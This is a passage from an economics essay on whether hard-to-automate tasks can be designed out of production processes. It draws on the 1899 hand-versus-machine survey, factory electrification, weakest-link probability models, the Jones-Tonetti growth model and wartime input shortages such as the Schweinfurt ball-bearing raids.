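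The theory predicts that firms producing small quantities will not automate, while those producing medium quantities will automate steps of medium length. Very short steps would leave a machine idle too much of the time, and very long ones would require too much versatility. At high volumes, only the longest steps remain too expensive to automate. A redesign that merges several short steps could therefore create one that is worth leaving to a person. The researchers find a similar pattern in a survey of 15,700 steps used to make 671 products in the United States in the late nineteenth century. They expect robots, which are more versatile than traditional machines, to make longer steps worth automating.

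A merged step is not always harder for machines, however. In the optoelectronics factories, consolidation moved work from assembly, where people still did much of it, to fabrication, which every firm had already largely automated. The integrated circuit did the same on a much larger scale by replacing the soldering of separate components with chemical and optical processes that no person could do by hand. If a firm instead merges several tasks into one that only a skilled worker can do, it may employ fewer people but find those who remain harder to replace.

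## How often hard tasks have been designed out, and where they have not

Steel, the machine-harvested tomato and the integrated circuit are famous because they worked. Companies seldom publicise redesigns they abandoned, and historians have less reason to write about them. A collection of well-known cases therefore makes designing out a hard task look easier than it is, and cannot be used to estimate how often such attempts fail.

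The tasks that people still do by hand are also a selected group. Most employers would have liked to get rid of them, so these tasks have usually survived attempts to automate them or design them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry starts with 100 difficult tasks. Its engineers have a 30% chance per decade of designing out each of 50 tasks and no chance with the other 50. They can expect to eliminate 15 tasks in the first decade. After 50 years, only about 8 of the first 50 are left, alongside all of the other 50. In the next decade, the engineers can expect to eliminate two or three of the remaining 58, compared with about nine if the first decade's 15% success rate still applied.

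This reasoning is weaker where few people have tried. Growers had always picked tomatoes by hand when Jack Hanna began breeding one that a machine could harvest, but that history was weak evidence of his chances because so few breeders had worked on the problem. New materials and better robots can also make a redesign practical after earlier attempts have failed.

### What became of the occupations of 1950

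In one of the few systematic counts, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. He attributed the disappearance of only one, the elevator operator, largely to automation. Others disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because the technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives his other totals as 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence.

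Obsolescence is the closest of these categories to a bypass. People still send messages over long distances, but neither a person nor a machine has to tap them out in Morse code. Obsolescence ended five of the occupations and automation ended one, but such small numbers are weak evidence that bypass has ended more occupations than automation has. More than 230 of the occupations survived in some form.

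Occupations are also a poor proxy for tasks, because each one combines many tasks. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of weavers still rose, because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. A count of occupations would not show this change. It would not show the effect of the shipping container either, since there are still dockworkers even though they no longer fit mixed cargo into a container ship's hold.

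An occupation can also shrink while its tasks continue. Desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages they had previously sent to typesetters, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters. Airline kiosks moved work from ticket agents to passengers. Even elevator operators were only partly replaced by automation, since passengers now press the buttons.

Bessen's count is better evidence of how rarely machines take over every task in an occupation. In 2013 Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, according to Bessen, employers had not fully automated any of them.

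### A count of tasks from 1899

A much older survey comes closer to giving a base rate for tasks. In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production. His agents studied pairs of establishments that made the same narrowly defined product, one by traditional methods and the other with machines. They listed the tasks in each, recorded how long each took, and noted which hand tasks corresponded to which machine tasks. The results, published in 1899, were too complex for statisticians of the time to aggregate.

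In *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitized the survey and analysed 610 pairs of manufacturers, covering 7,152 hand tasks and 12,473 machine tasks.

| What happened to the hand task | Share of hand tasks | Share of hand labour time |
|---|---|---|
| It had no counterpart in machine production | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| It matched a single machine task | 67.3% | 60.4% |
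| It split into several machine tasks | 13.4% | 19.2% |
| It merged with others into one machine task | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Several hand tasks became several different machine tasks | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Only about one hand task in 23 disappeared. Manufacturers kept most of the old steps and did them much faster, sometimes with steam or water power and sometimes still with hand tools. On average, making the same quantity of a product took a seventh as much labour time as before.

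The 4.4% may include some work that had only moved to suppliers. A traditional shoemaker spent about 54 minutes per pair carving lasts, the wooden forms around which he built the shoes. The factory bought standard lasts from specialist suppliers, who turned them on lathes. Because the factory used the same lasts for thousands of pairs, most of the carving did disappear, but customers had to accept standard sizes instead of shoes made for their own feet.

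The figure is probably too low in other ways. The agents compared manufacturers of the same product, so they could not record savings from changing the product, such as replacing wrought iron with steel. A bypass can also be missed when tasks are merged. For example, a shoemaker used one awl to lock the shoe's shank in place and another to attach the outsole, but a heavy sewing machine did both in one operation.

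The survey was not a random sample, and it omitted products that nobody had managed to mechanize, because every pair included a working machine method. The agents also did not rate how difficult each task would be for a machine. The 4.4% describes ordinary tasks in industries where mechanization had succeeded. The rate for hard tasks could be higher, since engineers have more reason to avoid a step that no machine can do, or lower, if the features that make a task hard to mechanize also make it hard to eliminate.

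A third of the tasks in machine production were new. About 15% of these new tasks were tending steam engines, and about 20% were supervision and inspection. Atack and colleagues point out that new tasks took up 15.8% of machine labour time, about five times the share of hand labour time that the abandoned tasks had taken. But machine production took only a seventh as many hours in total, so the new tasks took roughly 2% of the original hours, slightly less than the 3% that disappeared. Mechanization therefore added many more kinds of human work than it eliminated, even though it needed far fewer hours for the same output. The number of kinds matters for self-sufficiency because a factory stops if nobody fires its steam engine, however few hours that job takes.

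In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) estimate that powered machines accounted for only a quarter to a third of the gain in productivity. In earlier work, they also credit the division of labour, with most factory workers doing a single task.

### Clothes, houses and soft fruit

Sewing clothes, building houses and picking soft fruit have resisted both automation and redesign for decades.

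Sewing machines automated stitching in the mid-nineteenth century, but people still have to line up pieces of limp cloth and guide them under the needle. In 2016 the American inventor Jonathan Zornow tried stiffening the cloth. His company, Sewbo, soaked it in a water-soluble plastic so that an ordinary industrial robot could sew a T-shirt, then washed the plastic out. SoftWear Automation, which grew out of research at Georgia Tech, left the cloth soft and used cameras to track it. The US defence research agency DARPA gave the project $1.25 million in 2012. In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer Tianyuan Garments announced a $20 million factory in Arkansas that would use SoftWear's robots to make T-shirts for Adidas. By 2025 neither method had spread far, and people at sewing machines still made most of the world's clothes.

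In 1995 the Japanese company Shima Seiki introduced a machine that knits a whole sweater from yarn, with no pieces to cut out or sew together. This works for knitwear but not for woven shirts or jeans. CreateMe, a Californian company, has been trying to join pieces of clothing with adhesive instead of stitching, but a machine would still have to position the cloth.

Adidas tried to bring shoemaking closer to its customers with two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Ansbach, Germany, and Atlanta. It planned for each to make about 500,000 pairs a year, when it was selling around 400 million worldwide. In November 2019 it announced it would close both plants by April 2020 and use some of their methods at suppliers in Vietnam and China.

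House builders have had similar disappointments on a larger scale. In 1969 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development launched Operation Breakthrough to bring mass production to housing. It selected 22 building systems and spent tens of millions of dollars, some of it on almost 3,000 homes at nine demonstration sites, but most of the systems never found a lasting market. Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion to make building parts in its own factories and manage projects from design to construction, but filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. In 2024 only about 3% of new single-family houses in America were modular or built from prefabricated panels. Even these methods mostly move the work to a factory, where people usually still put the walls together.

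Mobile homes, which are counted separately in American statistics, did much better. Manufacturers shipped more than 500,000 in 1972, though only about 100,000 in 2024. A factory can build the same model many times on a steel chassis and ship it almost complete, which leaves much less work to do on site.

Strawberries ripen over several weeks, so pickers must return to each plant many times. The fruit also hides under leaves and bruises easily. Many growers have simplified the surroundings by raising the plants on gutters at about waist height, where the fruit hangs clear of the leaves. Tortuga, an American company that built robots to pick strawberries grown this way, raised $20 million in 2021. That year AppHarvest, a greenhouse company in Kentucky, bought Root AI, another maker of picking robots, for about $60 million, then went bankrupt in 2023. Oishii, which grows strawberries indoors,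 bought Tortuga's technology in 2025, when people were still picking most fresh strawberries by hand.

### Electric motors and the layout of factories

A redesign can also look like a failure for years before it succeeds. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) uses the electrification of American factories to explain why a wave of innovation in electronics had raised measured productivity so little.

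In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. Workers had to fill the oilers, which could number in the thousands in a large plant, and shorten the belts as they stretched.

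Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. At first, they usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. A few adopted "unit drive", with a separate motor for every machine, which eliminated the work on the overhead belts and oilers. Unit drive also let manufacturers install cranes where the shafts had been in the way and arrange the machines in the order of production, so that workers carried materials shorter distances.

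Moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate cited in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). Energy was usually between 0.5 and 3% of the cost of production, so cheaper power alone could not have saved much. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

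Electric motors provided less than 0.5% of mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s and about 5% in 1899. They did not provide more than half until around 1920. According to Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the next ten years. David found that the surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, he says electrification was slow largely because factory owners could not profitably replace buildings and equipment that still worked, even though these were better suited to steam or water power.

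David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, warns against assuming that every major redesign takes about 40 years. He defends the comparison between motors and computers, but says that the path of a new technology depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. The economist Jack Triplett had objected that computers were getting cheaper so much faster than electricity had that the old timetable was irrelevant. David replied with estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7% a year for electric power from 1899 to 1948. He also argued that the pace depended on both the technology's price and how easily firms could change everything around it.

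More recent research separates the time factories took to adopt electricity from the time they waited for the benefits. In North Carolina, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron followed individual mills and found that those that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to the others. Mills with water power were less likely to switch than those with steam, which fits David's point about existing equipment. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Some of the delay therefore also came from limited finance and a limited grid.

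*Powering Up Productivity*, which uses county data on American industries from 1890 to 1940, reports rapid, lasting gains in labour productivity and says that changes in organisation came quickly with electrification. If so, the long national delay came mostly from slow adoption, and a company building a new factory could benefit much sooner. The American surge may not have been typical. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus from electricity.

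### Conditions for a successful redesign

Hard tasks are much easier to design out when producers are free to change the product. Machines shake raspberries and blueberries off the bush for processors, who can use damaged fruit, and processing tomatoes moved to machines for the same reason. Supermarkets, however, need berries that look good and keep for several days. Clothing companies also have less freedom, because customers want the softness that makes cloth difficult for robots to handle. Sewbo's solution was to stiffen the cloth and later wash it soft again, which added two steps.

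Control over the whole chain matters because a redesign often requires several organisations to change at once. Ford could stop using invoices because it ran both the purchasing department and the receiving dock, whereas container shipping took ten years to become a regular transatlantic service. But control is not sufficient, and Katerra failed even after bringing much of its supply chain into one company. It could not standardise its customers' land or the local rules they had to follow. Makers of mobile homes avoided more of these differences by selling a finished product, although local zoning kept it out of many places.

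Uniform inputs, such as the yarn in a knitting machine, make a redesign easier, but often the redesign itself creates them. Cargo was no more uniform in 1956 than in 1932, but the container let cranes grip every load in the same way. A lack of uniform inputs is therefore a serious obstacle only if nobody can find an affordable way to create them. Strawberry growers, for example, can put their plants at the same height, but the berries still ripen at different times.

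Large volumes help pay for changes that a company must make all at once, such as merging parts or building a new factory. The Speedfactories would have made only about 0.25% of Adidas's shoes, so Adidas had few pairs over which to spread the factories' development cost. Katerra also needed a steady flow of projects to keep its factories busy. A company that leaves something out needs much less volume to benefit. Tesla, for example, would have saved labour by dropping its battery mats even if it had made only a few hundred cars.

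Cheap labour reduces the incentive to redesign. California's growers adopted the tomato harvester as they were losing their Mexican guest workers. In 2024, by contrast, the US government approved more than 380,000 temporary farm jobs for foreign workers, which gave fruit growers an alternative to buying robots. But expensive labour does not guarantee a solution, as American house building shows.

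A hard task may also survive because wages are low. Clothing companies have long been able to move production to countries with lower wages, so they had less reason to pay for a difficult redesign. If sewing had always been expensive, the fact that people still do it would be stronger evidence that nobody could design it out.

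## What alternative processes do to a weakest-link calculation

In the 1899 survey of American manufacturing, only about one hand task in 23 disappeared when producers switched to machines. Even a rate that low can affect a forecast of when a process could run without people. If machines can already do almost all of the tasks in the process, the date depends on the few that remain, and a redesign only has to avoid those.

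### The best of several weakest links

Let *aᵢ* measure how well machines do task *i*, and let *r* be the level at which they no longer need human help. (For simplicity, *r* is the same for every task.) A single recipe can run without people only if machines reach that level on its worst task:

*minimum of aᵢ over the recipe's tasks ≥ r*

When a product has several recipes, only one of them has to pass. The calculation therefore finds the lowest score in each recipe and takes the highest of those results:

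*maximum over recipes of (minimum of aᵢ over that recipe's tasks) ≥ r*

If machines score 0.9 at putting meat on a grill, 0.3 at turning a patty and 0.6 at adding the lettuce and sauce, the flat-top kitchen scores 0.3 overall. The clamshell kitchen has no turning step, so it scores 0.6. If *r* is 0.5, only the clamshell kitchen can run without people. If *r* is 0.8, neither can, and an even better grill would not help because adding the lettuce and sauce is now the weakest step.

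Adding a recipe can raise the maximum but not lower it, because producers can ignore a bad recipe. A recipe is ready once machines can do all its tasks, and a product is ready once any of its recipes is. A new recipe can therefore make the product ready sooner but not later, so a forecast based only on today's recipe gives an upper bound on the wait.

The bound holds only if the list of today's tasks is complete, since a missing task could make the true date later. The new recipe also has to include the work of making and repairing its equipment, and any merged step that has become a new weak link. The bound is exact if nobody finds a better recipe.

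### A worked example

Consider a process with 100 tasks. By some future date, machines have a 99% chance of mastering each of 97 tasks and a 50% chance of mastering each of the other three. If all these chances are independent, the probability that machines can run the whole process is:

*0.99⁹⁷ × 0.5³ = 0.377 × 0.125 ≈ 4.7%*

Now suppose engineers find an alternative to each hard task, made up of two new tasks that machines have a 90% chance of mastering. Each alternative works with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The process gets stuck at that point only if the original and the alternative both fail, so the chance of getting past it is:

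*1 − (0.5 × 0.19) = 0.905*

The chance for the whole process rises to 0.377 × 0.905³, or about 28%. This is six times as high as before, even though a process that used all three alternatives would have 103 tasks instead of 100. An alternative can help even if it is less likely to work than the original. If machines had only a 70% chance at each new task, each alternative would work 49% of the time, but the chance for the whole process would still be about 16%.

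The gain depends on the alternative working when the original does not. Suppose the original task needs a robot hand with a good sense of touch, and the 50% is the chance that somebody builds one. If the two new tasks need the same hand, the alternative can work only when the original does too. The chance at each hard point is then 50% again, and the chance for the whole process falls back to 4.7%.

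| What happens at each hard point | Chance of getting past it | Chance for the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| There is no alternative | 50% | 4.7% |
| The alternative fails whenever the original does | 50% | 4.7% |
| The alternative works in 40% of the cases where the original fails | 70% | 13% |
| The alternative is independent of the original | 90.5% | 28% |
| A redesign eliminates the task and adds none | 100% | 38% |

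In the robot-hand case, the mistake was in the 90% estimates. An alternative that fails whenever the original does can work at most half the time, so its chance of working cannot be 81%. If 81% is right even after allowing for shared obstacles, the alternative must sometimes work where the original fails. The whole process then has at least a 20% chance of success, provided the three hard points are independent.

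The three hard tasks may not be independent, though. If one good robot hand would solve all three, the original recipe's chance is 0.377 × 0.5, or about 19%, and independent alternatives raise the chance only to about 29%. Mistaking one obstacle for three therefore underestimates the old recipe and exaggerates what a redesign can add.

The easy tasks cap the result at 38% however well the redesigns work. If the chance of mastering each one were 98% instead of 99%, the cap would be 14%.

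### A growth model with a fixed set of tasks

This example covers only whether machines could do everything. Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much the remaining human tasks hold back output in the meantime.

In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. More of one task is a poor replacement for another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how good a replacement it is. At 0, production needs its tasks in fixed proportions, while at 1 or above no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Leaving out the weights they give to different tasks, output is:

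*Y = Z × (sum over tasks of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

Here *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* and *Z* covers other influences on productivity. When σ is 0.3, the inner exponent is about −2.3. A scarce task therefore adds a large term to the sum and lowers output, while a very abundant task adds almost nothing to the sum.

Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, according to estimates from American data. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more and more tasks. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth by 2023.

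Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth under two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% in 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. These numbers are preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports a 75-year delay before any growth explosion.

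Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can never do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If they can eventually do every task, growth explodes. At the slower speed, the two paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years.

A bypass is easy to represent in this model. Eliminating a task has the same effect as having an unlimited amount of it, because in both cases its term in the sum is zero. Jones and Tonetti's formula for unlimited automation can therefore also be used for a bypass:

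*output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))*

Eliminating tasks that account for 2% of costs raises output by only about 0.9%, so designing out a few tasks does little for growth while many other human tasks remain. But if redesigns eliminated the 3% of tasks that machines could never do, the economy would switch from slow to explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, so a new method can't eliminate a task and counts only as a "new procedure" for doing it. They considered letting new products bring new tasks, but found that this made the model much more complicated and left many of its predictions unchanged.

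Their measurements also leave out tasks that have disappeared. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. For the motor industry, their instructions limited the list to tasks that were part of production in 1950 and still are today, which excludes any step that a redesign eliminated in between.

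If an industry had 100 human tasks in 1950, and machines took over 60 while redesigns eliminated 10, the list would show 60 of 90 tasks automated, or 67%, even though 70% of the original tasks no longer needed people. But the list also leaves out human tasks that did not exist in 1950, and the 1899 survey found far more new tasks than vanished ones. The omissions could therefore make the model too pessimistic or too optimistic.

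Errors in these lists could matter a lot. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halve the measured rate of automation, that estimate falls to 0.1 percentage points.

### Two critics and some possible answers

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier version of the model, in which new ideas improve productivity across all tasks through a single common stock of knowledge. Coey expects firms to direct research at whichever tasks are holding them back. This is close to the case for bypass, although he writes about making those tasks more productive and does not suggest eliminating them.

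He also proposes adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms can accumulate through investment and assign to tasks people do now. He would track ideas about AI separately from other ideas, so that AI could speed up its own improvement. He also suggests that people and machines may do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better machines would make people more productive.

Jones and Tonetti could answer some of this with their model. Firms have always had reason to direct research at expensive human work, and Jones and Tonetti already assume that the tasks firms automate next tend to have above-average labour costs. The historical rate of automation, about 2% of the remaining human tasks a year, reflects that incentive. Digital workers are a kind of capital, so adding them would change little unless they were good at the tasks still left to people.

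Coey's doubts about the parameters that govern research are harder to answer. He argues that AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, in which case past data would no longer be a good guide. But he has not built an alternative model and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He is right that whether production needs people depends more on when machines can do the last human task than on the elasticity. But the elasticity would still affect growth, because a slow task can hold back output even if a machine does it. McCluskey himself expects energy limits to become a weak link.

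Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey's date for the necessary tasks is much earlier, about 2030. He bases it mainly on the increasing length of the cognitive tasks that AI systems can complete, and he expects physical work to follow the same pattern. This expectation is the weakest part of his argument, because progress on computer tasks is little evidence about the hands and repairs that worry Timothy Lee. He makes a better point about the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023 and so could hardly show a recent change in the trend.

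Neither critic pays much attention to the model's fixed set of tasks. If they objected to it, Jones and Tonetti could answer that their model already treats redesign as a new way of doing an existing task. If the task is "move goods across the ocean", the shipping container is a new procedure for it. Their productivity figures also come from decades in which firms were constantly redesigning their processes, so the figures include whatever redesign contributed. Redesign would then change the forecast only if AI made it more common or more effective.

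This answer works well for broad tasks but is less convincing for the 3% that machines supposedly can never do, because almost any task can look impossible to automate if it is described narrowly enough. Rewiring a building might always need an electrician, for example, but it might be possible to get power to the rooms without one.

### Work that growth can do without

McCluskey thinks some human tasks may resist automation without slowing growth. Restrepo (2025) makes a similar distinction mathematically in *We Won't be Missed*. Work is a *bottleneck* if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit, does too. It is *accessory* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded.

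Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work might include producing energy, delivering goods, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, while accessory work might include crafts, fine dining, some customer support and academic economics. He stresses that these are guesses, because which work is a bottleneck depends on what people want in the future and how they produce it.

He then assumes that computers, with machines attached where necessary, can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If only people worked on one bottleneck, its output would stay fixed while all other output grew, until using computers there became worthwhile. People may keep some accessory work because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Output then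 grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo assumes that machines will be able to do everything, so his result is not evidence that they will or of when they might. It does show that a list of all human jobs can overstate the obstacles to growth. People may keep doing accessory work, unlike bypassed work, but a forecaster can remove both from the list of weak links.

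The list would be different again for self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. Restrepo counts feeding and sheltering people as a likely bottleneck, but an AI population that had outlived humanity would not need this work. On the other hand, AI systems might depend on a small human crew at any scale of production, even if that crew did not limit growth. Restrepo's model cannot represent such a crew, because it assumes that doubling every input exactly doubles output.

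### How neighbouring steps affect a hard one

So far, each task has had its own score. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a firm gives a step to AI can also depend on the steps before and after it.

In their model, a worker can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. AI can also do several consecutive steps as a *chain*, with the worker checking only the final output. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it saves the worker from doing or checking the steps in between. Its expected cost is:

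*time to check the last step ÷ probability that every step in the chain succeeds*

One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI. With AI, the second would take an average of 3.5 ÷ 0.3, or 11.7, units of checking, compared with 6 units by hand. A worker who did the first two steps by hand and used AI for the third would need 35.4 units in total.

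If AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds in only about 26% of attempts. But each attempt takes 4 units to check, so the expected total is 15.6. AI does the second step even though a person is better at it, because doing it by hand would break the chain, and somebody would then have to do or check the laborious first step.

The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a process has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand takes the fewest units, 28. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. A firm could therefore make AI more useful by reordering the steps without eliminating any.

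Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on American occupations and business processes, combined with records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. They found that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbours it also does. For the occupations, they had to use a language model to work out the order of the tasks, but the results were similar for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. This is a correlation, and neighbouring steps may share some other trait that makes them suitable for AI.

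The model also predicts sudden changes. Better AI may have little effect until automating a longer chain of steps becomes worthwhile, and then a firm hands over several steps at once. Slow early adoption would then be weak evidence that later adoption will be slow.

Chaining still requires a person to check the end of each chain. Demirer and colleagues, like Jones and Tonetti, also hold the set of steps fixed. Their model assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the checker's time. That is reasonable for a draft report, which AI can write again, but a robot that drops a silicon wafer destroys it.

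### Why substitution is easier in the long run

Once a firm has its equipment, it can do little to replace one input with another. In 1955, a shipping line that bought more ships still needed gangs of dockworkers to load them. Twenty years later, it could replace much of their labour with containers and cranes. Someone measuring substitution in 1955 would have correctly concluded that ships could not replace dockworkers, but would have learned little about what a different technique could do.

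*Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015) presents a formal model of this, in which firms choose from a range of technologies but switching is costly. Capital and labour can therefore be hard to substitute for each other in the short run, but easier to substitute once firms have had time to change their methods.

The same issue arises in a debate about whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI systems from rapidly improving their own software. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, points out that most estimates of substitution cover short periods and that longer-run estimates tend to be higher. It cites Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that people eventually invent production processes suited to the new mix of inputs.

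The note also compares a "weakest link" view of AI research with a "strongest link" view. If researchers have several routes to better AI and need only one to work, a shortage of computing power stops progress only if it blocks every route. This argument again takes the maximum over recipes, and it has the same weakness, because all the routes might need large experiments.

Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on the elasticity they choose, σ. With their σ of 0.3, automating all cognitive work raises output by 19%. The gain would be 50% with σ at 0.5, and 238% with σ at 0.75.

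Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer. Their 0.3 applies to substitution between tasks, while their model lets capital replace labour more easily as firms automate more tasks. They also note that the share of American private-business income going to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if more computing were a poor substitute for everything else. But firms in their model adjust only by giving existing tasks to machines. The model omits the other long-run option, which is to adopt a technique that does not need those tasks.

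The time it takes to switch to a new process depends on the work. The Forethought note suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. Physical industries also have to replace ships, furnaces and factories, which can take many years even when the new method clearly works, as it did with container shipping. But firms had little need to hurry in that case. The wartime shortages and interrupted gas supplies that other producers have faced are a better test of how fast they can change techniques when they must.

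## What happened when economies lost a supposedly essential input

In 1943 American planners concluded that Germany could hardly go on making weapons without the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt. In 2022 German politicians and executives warned that whole industries would close without Russian energy. Both groups judged an input indispensable by looking at what production was using at the time. Much of the supply then stopped, so these cases are a rare test of whether the inputs a process uses are a good guide to the ones it needs.

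In both cases the missing input was a material, not labour. The workers, engineers and managers were still there to find ways around the shortage. A material also has many separate uses, so people can save what is left for the most important ones. The cases are good evidence of how people adapt production to a material shortage, but only indirect evidence about production that has lost those people.

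### Why planners chose ball bearings

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn on a ring of steel balls, which greatly reduces friction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt*, a typical aircraft engine used more than 1,000 bearings and an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun used 47.

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, ordered a study of how far bombing could weaken the German war effort before an invasion. The committee that carried it out included financiers, a historian and intelligence officers, but no specialist in industrial engineering, according to *The CBO Plan* in the official American history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

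The committee asked how much of each product the German forces needed at a minimum, and what stocks and substitutes they had, rather than assuming that Germany needed everything it used. Earlier analysts had learned to ask such questions when they studied American railways. Railway experts told them that any cut in capacity would seriously affect the war effort, but on further study the analysts estimated that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without any harm to the war effort.

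Ball bearings still came second on the committee's list, after aircraft. The Schweinfurt plants made about half of the Axis supply, and British and American experts believed that building up large stocks was impractical. The committee expected an attack to take effect within a month. Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, dismissed such bottlenecks as "panacea targets", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*. He also claimed his crews could not find a town that small at night.

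### How German industry coped

On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt and lost 36 of them. In September the plants there made 35% as many bearings as before the raid. A second attack on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and stayed away for the next four months. These figures come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected German factories, collected their records and questioned the country's surviving leaders. If plants elsewhere kept up their output, Germany as a whole lost about a third of its bearing production that September.

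The German government gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, and he began dispersing the ball-bearing industry. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than machines, which made it easier to restart production. Manufacturers drew on substantial stocks that Allied experts had thought did not exist, and redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing wherever they could. Sweden also kept supplying bearings. Golson (2012), in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, estimates that the Swedish industry provided about 58% of German supplies, but most of this came from its subsidiaries inside Germany, and direct imports made up only about a tenth.

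Some factories ran so short that they sent motorcyclists to Schweinfurt to bring back cases of bearings. But production had recovered by the autumn of 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found "no evidence" that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

Part of the explanation is that the German economy had a lot of slack. Many factories worked a single shift, relatively few women had industrial jobs, and there was plenty of spare machinery. American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) includes a recollection by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the survey's directors, that the great raids on Hamburg eased the labour shortage there because people who had worked in the city's banks, shops and restaurants became available to the shipyards.

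### Olson's argument about essential goods

The American economist Mancur Olson took up the ball-bearing puzzle in 1962, and the economic historian Mark Harrison describes Olson's explanation in a VoxEU column. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings, in which the shaft slides inside a lubricated sleeve, would also work. When ball bearings ran short, they fitted plain bearings in those machines and kept the ball bearings for the much smaller number that needed them.

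Olson concluded that some uses of a good can be essential, but the good itself, as a rule, is not. A rich society uses even food partly for luxury. Before the Second World War, Britain got almost two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 food imports were arriving at half the rate they had in the war's first nine months, and British farms made up only part of the loss. Yet the calories each person consumed hardly changed. The government rationed the more luxurious foods but never rationed bread or potatoes during the war. Some poorer countries had been much closer to feeding themselves when the war began, but they had fewer unimportant uses to give up and went hungrier.

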